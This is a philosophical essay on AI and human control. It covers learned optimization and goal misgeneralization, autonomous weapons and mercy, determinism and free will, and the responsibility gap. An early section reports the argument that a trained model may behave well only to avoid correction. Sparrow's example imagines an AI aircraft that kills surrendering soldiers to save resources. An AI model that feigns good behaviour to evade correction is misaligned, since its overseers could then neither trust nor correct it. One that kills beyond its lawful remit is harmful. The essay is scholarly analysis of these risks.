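In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have yourself put into hibernation. A capsule that stays in one place might not survive, so you design a robot to carry it around, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, and you will be asleep when it needs instructions, so it must be able to assess its situation, make plans and set its own goals. Some of those goals may turn out to be foolish, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission of protecting you.

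Dennett compares us to the robot. On Richard Dawkins's view of evolution, bodies are survival machines that help genes get copied, but we also have interests that don't serve that end. People use contraception, enter monasteries and die for strangers. Dennett used the comparison to argue that our thoughts get their meaning in much the same way as the robot's states do, so he accepts much of step 2. But his robot can betray the sleeper because of the same abilities that made it worth building, so the sleeper has a lot to lose.

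Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) applied the comparison to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some objective. The resulting model may itself search for ways to achieve an objective, just as evolution produced humans who plan. But training selects for good behaviour, and two different objectives can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. The model may then have the wrong objective, and nobody will notice until it meets a situation where the two objectives lead to different behaviour. They also argued that a model that understood its training might behave well to avoid correction.

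This argument was theoretical and did not establish that any existing model had aims of its own. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) later demonstrated part of the problem on a small scale. They trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still get through the level, but it had not learned to go to the coin as its trainers intended, and this is true whether or not the agent had any wants.

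Someone who hands a decision to an AI system can therefore lose control of that decision in two ways. The system may serve the developer's aims at the expense of her own if training works well, or aims that nobody chose if it works badly. Better training reduces the second risk but makes the developer's influence more reliable, which won't reassure a customer who distrusts the developer.

The comparison with evolution has limits. Natural selection involves no foresight or advance testing, whereas developers can test and retrain a model, so they have a better chance of getting the aims they intended. More importantly, natural selection has no aims. When a couple uses contraception, no plan fails, and nobody is worse off because the couple's genes aren't copied. But a hospital that hands its drug orders to a machine aims to make its patients better, and they will suffer if the machine pursues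 something else.

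## Does the case for human control need soldiers who could have done otherwise?

Guidance control doesn't require a person to have had alternatives, which is one reason the argument from determinism has little force against a theory built on it. But some of the best-known objections to autonomous weapons do appeal to alternatives. Critics argue that a soldier with an enemy in his sights can decide not to fire, while a machine can't. If determinism is true, a soldier who fires apparently couldn't have held back either, so the contrast seems to disappear.

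### The man holding up his trousers

While fighting Franco's forces in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but said the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot at Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

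The political theorist Michael Walzer retold this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), along with others about soldiers who declined to kill an enemy who was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. The laws of war allowed them to shoot, but Walzer thought their refusals reflected something fundamental to the rules of war, because each man recognised that his enemy's life was as valuable as his own.

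Several critics of autonomous weapons fear that such refusals will disappear. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that these weapons carry out targeting decisions their human programmers have made. He objected that they replace human agency with artificial agency at the point of killing, because they lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he calls this the Argument from Human Agency. Human agency here means refusing to carry out an order. An autonomous weapon's choice of enemy soldier may be unpredictable, but once it has selected one, nobody can revise the decision to kill him.

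Combatants have no moral claim against the enemy not to be killed, so one might ask what is wrong with never sparing them. Leveringhaus answers that morality involves more than rights, and that a killing can be permissible even though it would be better not to carry it out. But if nobody owes the running man his life, saving enough other lives could justify using the weapon that kills him. Leveringhaus accepts this, and says his argument "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar".

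Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, describes the moment when a soldier thinks "It's lawful, but it's awful" and holds his fire. Until now, force in war has had to be legal, and a human being has had to judge that it was warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. One of Heyns's examples is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

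The lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find the same idea in the structure of the law. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, so each side decides how much of that permission to use. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would always use all the force the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky grant, for the sake of argument, that such weapons might obey the law better than soldiers do. More boldly, they claim that autonomous weapons make outcomes fixed, "fueling a sense of determinism for all of those involved", whereas a human soldier may spare someone out of compassion or even on a "sheer whim". They think this openness of outcomes matters in itself, as part of human dignity.

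### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

A determinist will answer that Orwell's mercy was fixed in advance too. His upbringing, his politics, his poor aim and the sight of the trousers produced it, and each of these had earlier causes. If an automated battlefield is bad because the events on it are predetermined, the trenches in Spain were bad for the same reason.

Orwell's own case is awkward for the determinist because he did hold fire, which shows that he was able to. The objection has more force in the case of a soldier who shoots the running man, because it is open to doubt whether that soldier could have held fire.

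The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, set out fully in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), is the most influential argument that the soldier could not have done otherwise if determinism is true. As before, P₀ stands for the distant past, L for the laws of nature and the box for "necessarily", but P now means that the soldier fires. Van Inwagen writes N(p) to mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. His argument uses two rules. Rule alpha is that nobody has a choice about anything that is necessarily true. Rule beta is that if nobody has a choice about p or about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

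1. □[(P₀ & L) → P]. This is what determinism implies.
2. □[P₀ → (L → P)]. This restates step 1.
3. N[P₀ → (L → P)], from step 2 by rule alpha.
4. N(P₀). Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from steps 3 and 4 by rule beta.
6. N(L). Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N(P), from steps 5 and 6 by rule beta. Nobody, including the soldier, had a choice about whether he fired.

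Van Inwagen claims only that the soldier had no say over the things that determined what he would think and do. Unlike the lazy argument, his argument doesn't depend on fatalism or bypassing.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in the rules in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a coin, so it doesn't land heads. Nobody could have made sure that it would. The same is true of tails. The two rules together imply that nobody had a choice about whether the coin landed at all, yet anyone nearby could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by strengthening N, so that N(p) requires that nobody could have done anything after which p *might* have been false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the coin is no longer a counterexample.

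David Lewis's 1981 objection is harder to answer. If the soldier had held fire and the distant past had been the same, a law of nature would have had to fail slightly, perhaps in his brain a moment earlier. So if he was able to hold fire, he was able to do something that would have required a law to fail. Lewis thought people can have this ability, but he denied that anyone can break a law by their own act, for example by throwing a stone faster than light. He thought the consequence argument seems convincing because it is easy to confuse the two abilities. Incompatibilists find the ability Lewis accepts nearly as incredible as the one he denies. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and much of their disagreement is about what it means to have been able to do something.

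### What "could have done otherwise" might mean

On the **unconditional** reading, the soldier could have held fire only if it was possible for him to do so given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Determinism rules this out by definition. Libertarians think free choices meet this standard, and van Inwagen's argument is meant to show that no weaker standard is enough.

G. E. Moore proposed a conditional reading in 1912, on which "the soldier could have held fire" means that he would have held fire if he had chosen to. A soldier whose actions are determined can easily pass this test, since what he does still depends on what he chooses. But so can people who plainly lacked the ability to do otherwise. A recruit may be too terrified to choose to lower his rifle, and it may still be true that he would have lowered it if he had chosen to.

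The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin defends a **dispositional** reading. She thinks the ability to choose is a bundle of dispositions, such as the disposition to notice reasons and to change one's mind in response to them. A person can have these without using them, just as sugar in a dry cupboard is still soluble and a French speaker keeps the ability while asleep. The terrified recruit has lost some of these dispositions, at least for the moment. An ordinary soldier has them even when he fires, and determinism doesn't take them away any more than it stops sugar being soluble. Critics reply that having a general ability doesn't mean a person could have used it on a particular occasion.

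Vihvelin partly answers this point by distinguishing narrow abilities from wide ones. A pianist locked in a room without a piano has the narrow ability to play, because she has the skill, but lacks the wide ability, because she has no opportunity.

Christian List argues that options exist at the level of agents. A psychologist describes a soldier by his orders, beliefs, character and feelings. Many arrangements of atoms fit that description, and even if physics is deterministic, some may lead him to fire and others to hold back. So both futures are possible at the level where we describe him as an agent. An incompatibilist will object that the soldier's atoms had only one of these arrangements, and it led him to fire. List replies that options are facts about agents, so bringing in the atoms changes the subject. This defends the way commanders and courts talk about options, but it is less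 likely to satisfy someone who wants to know whether this soldier deserves blame, since his atoms allowed only one outcome.

The comparison with machines also depends on how we read Leveringhaus's phrase. Suppose a weapon breaks off an attack whenever it detects a white flag. If it destroys a lorry without a flag, it could have done otherwise in a modest dispositional sense, because it would have held fire if there had been a flag. On the unconditional reading, no soldier could have done otherwise if determinism is true. Leveringhaus therefore needs an ability that soldiers have and current weapons lack.

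### Mercy with a history

Leveringhaus's examples suggest that the ability he values is the ability to hold fire out of pity. He says that pity, empathy and mercy can be strong motives not to kill, and that robots can't put down their guns out of pity for the man they have been programmed to target. The dispositional reading is enough for this ability. If Orwell would have fired at a fully dressed man with a rifle but held back at the sight of the trousers, his conduct responded to something that made the man pitiable. That can be true even if Orwell could not have fired given exactly the same past.

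It isn't clear that mercy is better when the merciful person could have acted otherwise. Soldiers sometimes say of an enemy they spared, "I just couldn't shoot him," and few listeners would admire them less for it. Daniel Dennett made the same point about Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told his judges, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther meant that his conscience left him no alternative, and he wasn't offering this as an excuse.

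In Vihvelin's terms, an autonomous weapon leaves the officer who launches it with the narrow ability to spare an enemy but takes away the wide one. She may be as capable of pity as Orwell was, but after launch she will not see the man with the trousers, and she could not call the weapon back if she did. Frankfurt's case suggests that she may still be responsible for the strike, but the running man needs someone whose refusal would stop it.

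The programmer also had a choice, since she could have declined to build the weapon or given it narrower targets, but she chose in advance and in the abstract. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides beforehand that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Human rights bodies have condemned such laws for preventing judges from considering the individual defendant. Even if a judge's choices are determined, she can learn something at the trial that the legislature didn't know when it passed the law, and act on it.

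Heyns's two thresholds are the easiest part of the case to reconcile with determinism. Suppose soldiers spare three of every hundred enemies they could lawfully kill. A weapon that obeys the law perfectly but spares nobody would kill those three. The true figure, whatever it is, doesn't depend on whether the soldiers' restraint had causes. Determinism doesn't undermine Shany and Shereshevsky's point about permission either. The law's permission works as they describe only if commanders and soldiers use it selectively, and people can do that even if determinism is true.

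### Does an open future matter in itself?

Shany and Shereshevsky's bolder claim is harder to defend. They say that their argument centres on the disappearance of choice itself, whatever the motive, and that people need to feel that matters of life and death are never entirely predetermined. If "predetermined" means fixed by the past and the laws of nature, their claim requires the unconditional reading. But if determinism is true, everything soldiers have ever done in battle was predetermined in this sense, so replacing them with autonomous weapons would not remove any such choice.

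Even if determinism is false, an open future by itself seems to be worth little. A weapon that spared one target in twenty at random would be no better at picking out a man holding up his trousers than the fair coin was at picking out an allergic patient. Most people would surely rather face Orwell than that weapon, even if his mercy was determined.

Orwell's mercy spared the running man, even if it was settled before Orwell was born. A libertarian may be right that the credit for it then isn't really Orwell's, but that objection concerns what Orwell deserves, not whether the man survived.

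Part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument rests on belief in free will rather than on free will itself. They say a dignified life includes the perception that nobody's story is scripted in advance, and they cite the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who thinks belief in free will is essential whether or not free will exists. Determinism couldn't refute this version of the argument. But they would then be asking armies to keep humans in control partly to protect what may be an illusion. The reason would also be weak, because someone under fire often can't tell whether a person or a program targeted them.

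Heyns's version is better. He points out that people facing a machine cannot hope that their enemy's humanity will save them. Someone can reasonably hope for an outcome that is already settled, as a patient does while waiting for biopsy results. The man on the parapet doesn't know what kind of soldier is aiming at him, and because some soldiers show mercy, his hope has a basis in fact. He might also hope that a machine will jam, but then he would be hoping for luck rather than mercy.

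Shany and Shereshevsky also appeal to Joseph Raz's ideal of autonomy, in which people are part authors of their own lives. Raz thought this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He didn't require choices to be uncaused. So the ideal can support human control without supporting the claim about an open future.

The argument from determinism does most damage to statements like Srđan Korać's, quoted in Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that the decision to kill must remain "exclusively an act of human free will". If this means libertarian free will and nobody has it, then no soldier has ever met the condition, and it would count against killing with rifles as much as against killing with autonomous weapons.

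### Soldiers as cogs

A more practical objection is that armies train the freedom to refuse out of their soldiers. Even Orwell (1943), who served in a revolutionary militia, wrote in *Looking back on the Spanish war* that discipline "is ultimately the same in all armies" and that officers have to enforce orders by punishment if necessary.

Heller cites statistics from Vietnam that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. He concludes that the mere possibility of a merciful exception is not a persuasive reason to reject autonomous weapons. But a soldier who fires in nearly every battle may still spare one man in one of them, so the figure doesn't quite measure how rare such exceptions are. It also has a disputed history. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in a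 given action, and the army changed its training partly in response. Later historians doubted that Marshall had ever collected the data. But if firing rates did rise between the Second World War and Vietnam, that suggests training can change how readily soldiers kill, so armies could also train them to use more discretion.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1950 that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. He contrasted this with using them as responsible human beings, so his warning assumes that people can be something other than cogs. Determinism doesn't remove that contrast. A soldier who can see his target, understand his order and refuse it is in a different position from one who can't, even if everything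 both do has been determined since birth.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz applies Wiener's warning to people who supervise weapons. She describes systems that sort sensor data and present possible targets to an operator, who approves one with a click. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let armoured vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could manually. The army stressed that a human would still pull the trigger. Schwarz argues that the speed and design of such systems gradually take away the operator's opportunity to exercise moral judgement.

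If she is right, putting a person in the loop will not preserve what Leveringhaus wants to preserve. Orwell had time to notice the trousers, but an operator with a few seconds and a list of "objects of interest" may never see such a detail. Leveringhaus considers the NATO pilots who bombed Serbia from 15,000 feet in 1999 without seeing their targets. He says they at least had to decide whether to push the button, but concedes that if an operator's chance to override a weapon is extremely small, there is less reason to treat autonomous weapons as unique. That would mean many existing weapons are worse than people assume. Shany and Shereshevsky count a weapon as under meaningful human control if an operator can intervene at some point during the engagement, but an army could satisfy that definition and still leave the operator no real opportunity for mercy.

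Heller agrees with Schwarz about many of the facts. He writes that human targets are little more than smudges on a screen to a drone operator on another continent. He concludes that the appeal to compassion is out of date, while Schwarz concludes that the machinery has already removed too much compassion. Her conclusion fits the evidence at least as well, because the weakening of a safeguard is no reason to abolish what remains of it.

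### Anger is human too

Soldiers also kill out of anger, fear and revenge, and Heller thinks that these emotions do far more harm than compassion does good. Much of the rest of his case concerns ordinary human error. He also questions whether mercy towards combatants is good at all. In one of Walzer's stories, from Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose. Leveringhaus partly agrees, since he thinks mercy would be inappropriate towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

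Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the problem of anger by defending choice instead of emotion. This doesn't help much, because a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target on a whim might also shoot a prisoner on a whim.

Renic and Schwarz (2023) give a better answer in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They accept that passion causes atrocities, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. In Vietnam, the American command measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy. Barack Obama later said that the machinery of drone strikes had started "becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz explain such cases using the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of three processes that weaken moral restraint. An authority approves the violence, routine removes the need to make decisions, and the killers stop seeing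 their victims as human. Kelman thought the first two processes also deprive the perpetrator of personal agency.

These examples count against the idea that removing emotion makes killing humane. They also support giving people chances to object and making it possible for their objections to stop what is happening. But they don't show that human presence prevents cold killing, since people staffed all of these systems and most went along.

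An army could make room for human mercy without making more room for anger, because the same decision-maker need not apply both of Heyns's thresholds. Suppose that a weapon fires only if its software finds no legal bar and a person also approves. The person could then spare a lawful target out of pity, but couldn't kill a civilian in anger if the software had recognised the civilian. This depends on the software being good at recognising civilians, which Leveringhaus doubts, and on the person having enough time and information to object. This arrangement would also be slower, and sometimes people on her own side would die as a result.

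### A weapon that holds its fire

Engineers might one day build restraint into weapons. Heller thinks a weapon could be programmed never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered it to. A merciful weapon would go further and sometimes spare people whom it could lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their argument from the permissive structure of the law. They are less sure how it would affect their argument from choice, because the weapon's restraint would be "pre-scripted".

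If they mean that earlier causes would fix the weapon's restraint, Orwell's may have been pre-scripted too. If they mean that somebody would have decided in advance whom to spare, the weapon does differ from Orwell, but in ways that don't depend on free will. A programmer who wrote a list of merciful exceptions would probably not have anticipated a man holding up his trousers. If the enemy learned that the weapon spared bathers, messengers might disguise themselves as bathers. A system that learned from examples instead of following a list might cope better with unexpected cases. Whether it would then be showing pity or only imitating it would make no difference to the man on the parapet, but it would matter to people who, like Walzer, value the recognition of a fellow creature.

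The army would also be able to design the weapon's mercy, as it never could Orwell's, and the people who ordered an attack could switch that mercy off. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that any state plans to build such a weapon.

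## If nobody deserves blame, does it matter that a machine cannot be held responsible?

Besides showing restraint, a soldier can be held responsible when an attack goes wrong. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, its commander may not have chosen the target, its programmers may not have foreseen the choice, and a court martial for the weapon would make little sense. Holding anybody responsible would then be unfair, and many philosophers treat this responsibility gap as a strong reason to keep humans in control. A free will sceptic can reply that nobody ever deserves blame, so a machine that can't deserve it is no worse than a soldier in this respect.

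### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault. Matthias thought this division was fair because it follows control. An operator who knows from the manual what the machine will do is in control of it.

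Learning machines don't fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The system no longer has the settings it left the factory with, because it has changed them in response to the people who use it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Nor is the delay an ordinary defect. The system learns by trial and error, and it can't improve without making errors. (Most of today's language models do not keep changing themselves in this way while people use them, but their developers still can't reliably predict what they will do, as the Claude break-ins showed.)

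Matthias accepted that some accidents have no culprit. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common, and he thought people could not realistically do without the machines.

He took his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, and added in a footnote that the practical problem stays the same however the debate about determinism turns out. If the sceptic's reply works, he was wrong about that.

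### Programmer, commander, weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

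If the programmers were careless, they are responsible. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thought blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

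The commander also knew that the weapon might go wrong, just as a commander who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepted this comparison for the weapons of his day. But shells don't choose their targets, and he argued that the more a weapon really chooses its own, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choice.

Sparrow argued that we can't hold the weapon responsible either, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and we can't punish something that doesn't suffer.

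Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a gun acts too independently for the officer who sent him to be in control, but he doesn't understand enough to bear the responsibility. Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why they were killed. On this view, an army that uses such weapons wrongs either the people the weapons kill or the officer who is blamed for something she did not control.

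Sparrow's argument assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is doubtful, because a gang leader who orders a murder is responsible for it even though the killer chose to obey. Sparrow set free will aside as too large a topic, but he contrasted autonomous agents with those whose actions are determined by their own nature or by other people's ends. If determinism is true, perhaps neither the weapon nor the commander is autonomous in this sense. In that case, the commander can't be excused on the grounds that the weapon acted autonomously, though she might be excused because she isn't autonomous herself.

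### The wish to see someone punished

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, described a different gap, between what people want after a harm and what they can justly have. When somebody hurts them, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more of the world's work, they will also cause more of the harm, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions for this kind of blame. People will want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability, since an insurer can compensate a victim's family for what a robot did but can't deserve punishment in its place.

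One answer is that the wish for retribution is a mistake. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, cites a debunking argument by Steven Kraaijeveld. A debunking argument explains where a belief comes from in a way that removes our reason to trust it. For example, a taste for revenge might have helped our ancestors scare off attackers whether or not any attacker deserved to suffer. If the wish for retribution comes from there, its strength is not evidence that anybody deserves punishment, and the lack of a suitable target is not a moral loss.

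Even a mistaken desire for retribution can cause trouble. Danaher warned that people rely on the law to deal with this desire, and that they may stop trusting the rule of law if it regularly fails to do so. Gogoshin is not sure that Kraaijeveld answers this. She thinks Peter Königs does, by pointing out that courts can still impose sanctions for their future effects, and that these sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice.

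The retribution gap might shrink if fewer people believed in free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2014 study by Azim Shariff and colleagues, in which people with a weaker belief in free will were less retributive about criminals but no less supportive of punishment that does some good. Learning about the neural causes of behaviour had a similar effect.

### The sceptic's case

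A free will sceptic thinks that retribution is never justified, whether the target is a robot or a murderer. She denies basic desert. The philosophers Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris suggest isolating it by imagining an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after they die, when no punishment can protect or improve anybody. If it would be right for this judge to treat a murderer even slightly worse than other people, the murderer deserves it in the basic sense.

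Galen Strawson argues that nobody could be responsible in the way such treatment requires, whether or not determinism is true. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
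3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make this choice only in the light of values she already had. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those values too.
5. That earlier choice required still earlier values, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

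Suppose an officer has trained herself to take more care over civilians. She would not have tried unless she already cared about them to some extent, and Strawson would ask where that concern came from.

Critics mostly attack step 2. Alfred Mele and Randolph Clarke think an act can be up to someone even if her character is not. Defenders of Strawson reply that this is hard to believe if nothing that contributed to the act was up to her. By true responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would make it intelligible for some people to deserve eternal torment in hell. The regress is persuasive against responsibility of that kind, but people who want an officer to answer for an air strike usually mean a less demanding kind.

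Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. If earlier causes determine an act, he thinks the person deserves no more blame than Professor Plum did when neuroscientists manipulated him. If the outcome depends on a chance event in the person's brain, chance, not the person, settles what she does. The remaining possibility is that people themselves, rather than events inside them, cause their decisions without anything making them do so. Pereboom grants that this would give them enough control to deserve blame, but thinks it doesn't fit our best physical theories.

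Caruso agrees with Pereboom about desert and has worked out how a state could deal with crime without relying on it. A state may quarantine someone who carries a dangerous disease, even though she did nothing to deserve it, because other people need protection. Caruso thinks it may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason, but should treat them no more harshly than protection requires.

If these philosophers are right, no soldier who ever shot a prisoner deserved to suffer for it. Blame is then equally out of place whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon fires, so AI creates no new responsibility gap as far as basic desert is concerned. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because nobody would deserve blame for what the weapons do must first show that somebody deserves blame for what soldiers do.

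But people speak of a responsibility gap only where they need somebody to be responsible. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody thinks anything is missing. The sceptic therefore has to say what purpose responsibility is needed for, and whether a machine makes that purpose impossible to achieve.

### What blame is for

Gogoshin takes up this question without assuming that scepticism is true. She accepts that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm AI causes, and asks what people would lose by having nobody to blame. Philosophers have said that people use blame to deter wrongdoing, teach others to notice moral reasons, protest against a wrong, and show everyone what the rules are. She groups these functions under two aims. One is to prevent harm by encouraging responsible behaviour. The other is to get wrongdoers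 to do what they owe, such as apologising, repairing the damage and changing their ways.

She then argues that blame serves both aims badly. Hanna Pickard's work on addiction suggests that blame makes it harder for people to change. A driver who obeys the speed limit only to avoid a fine has not learned to care about pedestrians. Many wrongdoers are too poor or disadvantaged to make amends, so they attract further blame for failing to.

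Gogoshin draws an alternative from Bruce Waller, another free will sceptic. Waller wrote that Toyota once sacked workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company then began treating reports of problems as valuable and looking for causes in the system instead of in one worker. According to Waller, its cars became known for their quality, and errors in air traffic control fell dramatically after a similar change. Two success stories from a committed opponent of blame are not strong evidence, particularly as Toyota also began to take its workers' expertise more seriously. But they show that an organisation can become safer while blaming people less.

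Gogoshin concludes that AI itself does not threaten what is valuable in the responsibility system. Engineers can limit where a machine works, estimate how often it errs, and train it further until the risk is acceptable. She thinks they can reform a machine more easily than anyone can reform a person.

Gogoshin thinks the real moral concerns lie elsewhere, including in how moral decisions are made. She cites the psychologists Molly Crockett, Jim Everett and David Pizarro, who found that people prefer to trust those who base moral decisions on emotions like guilt and empathy, not on weighing benefits and drawbacks. Gogoshin agrees that responding directly to moral reasons is valuable, because it helps people act well in situations that no rule covers. But she considers it too high a standard for AI, because people who count as responsible often just follow the rules to avoid blame.

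She also worries that the people behind the machines may release a system too early, give it too much authority or use it for bad ends. She proposes "front-end control", under which everyone with a legitimate stake in a system should endorse its use beforehand, knowing what it does, how often it fails and how. The system should also be necessary and serve the public interest.

This is already a form of human control, and it does not depend on anyone deserving blame. For weapons, it may even be stricter than meaningful human control. Gogoshin does not specify exactly who the legitimate stakeholders are, but villagers living under a drone's flight path surely have a stake, and no army is likely to get their consent.

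Her examples also count against her claim that AI leaves the valuable part of the system untouched. A no-blame system works because people notice their errors and can explain them, so an organisation that gives up blame needs explanations more than it did before. An air traffic controller who no longer fears punishment will report a near miss and describe what she was thinking. If her employer replaces the controller with software whose decisions nobody can explain, it also loses those reports, unless it builds something to take their place.

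### A drone kills a farmer

An officer sends an autonomous drone over a valley to destroy lorries carrying rocket launchers. It mistakes a load of irrigation pipes for rockets, destroys the lorry and kills the farmer driving it. When people ask who is responsible, they may mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complained that the debate lumps different kinds of responsibility together, and distinguished culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The table divides responsibility slightly differently, to separate the kinds that scepticism threatens from the kinds that the drone threatens.

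| Sense of responsibility | What it means here | If nobody deserves blame | If a drone, not a soldier, picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The officer, the engineers and the drone all helped to bring about the death | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Basic desert | Somebody deserves to suffer for it | Gone | Nothing further to lose |
| Answerability | Somebody must justify the attack to the family | Survives | Partly lost |
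| Duty to repair | Somebody must compensate the family and apologise | Survives if obligations do | Survives if a person or the army takes it on |
| Deterrence | The threat of a penalty makes people more careful | Survives | Works on people but not on the drone |
| Future conduct | Somebody must prevent the next death | Survives | Survives if somebody can correct or ground the drones |

The largest loss from delegation is in answerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is answerable for an act if it is connected to her capacity for judgement in a way that entitles others to ask her to justify it. Pereboom accepts this kind of responsibility. He thinks people may demand an answer because they have a right to protect themselves, because the answer may be a step towards reconciliation, and because having to give it may help the wrongdoer become a better person.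 None of these reasons requires basic desert or an uncaused choice. The officer had reasons for launching the drone, and she can state them even if determinism is true.

If a soldier had fired, the family could ask him why he took the pipes for rockets and whether he thought of waiting. The officer can justify sending the drone, but nobody judged that this lorry was carrying rockets. An engineer may be able to explain what happened inside the software, but Kiener stresses that answering for something morally means giving the reasons that seemed to justify it, not just listing causes. So delegation can create a gap in answerability even if it makes no difference to desert. The size of the gap depends on how much the officer decided. If she chose the criteria and knew that farmers used the road, she can answer for a good deal.

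Pereboom would also like to replace resentment with attitudes such as sorrow and disappointment, which don't assume that anyone deserves to suffer. A soldier who feels deep sorrow at having killed a farmer may check the next lorry more carefully. Engineers can retrain the drone, but only after somebody finds out what it did wrong.

Caruso's model suits the drone better than it does a soldier in one respect. A quarantined person loses freedom he doesn't deserve to lose, whereas a grounded drone loses nothing. The army could ground every drone of that type the same day, but somebody has to learn of the farmer's death, realise that it could happen again and have the authority to ground them. Pereboom and Caruso can therefore want a person in charge who can explain the attack and learn from it, and whom others can stop if she won't do so. They have no reason to want her to suffer for its own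 sake, and they needn't insist that she approve every shot.

Deterrence works by giving people a new cause to behave differently, so determinism doesn't prevent it from working. A penalty might make the manufacturer test its software on pipes, or make the officer pick a quieter road. Threatening people who can't affect the outcome does much less good. Waller argued that blaming them doesn't give them control and often teaches them helplessness.

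Belief in desert does, however, give people a reason not to punish the innocent. If deterrence were all that mattered, an army could achieve it by punishing a convenient officer who had done nothing wrong. Someone who believes in desert can object that the officer doesn't deserve it. A sceptic needs another objection, perhaps Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means, which doesn't mention desert.

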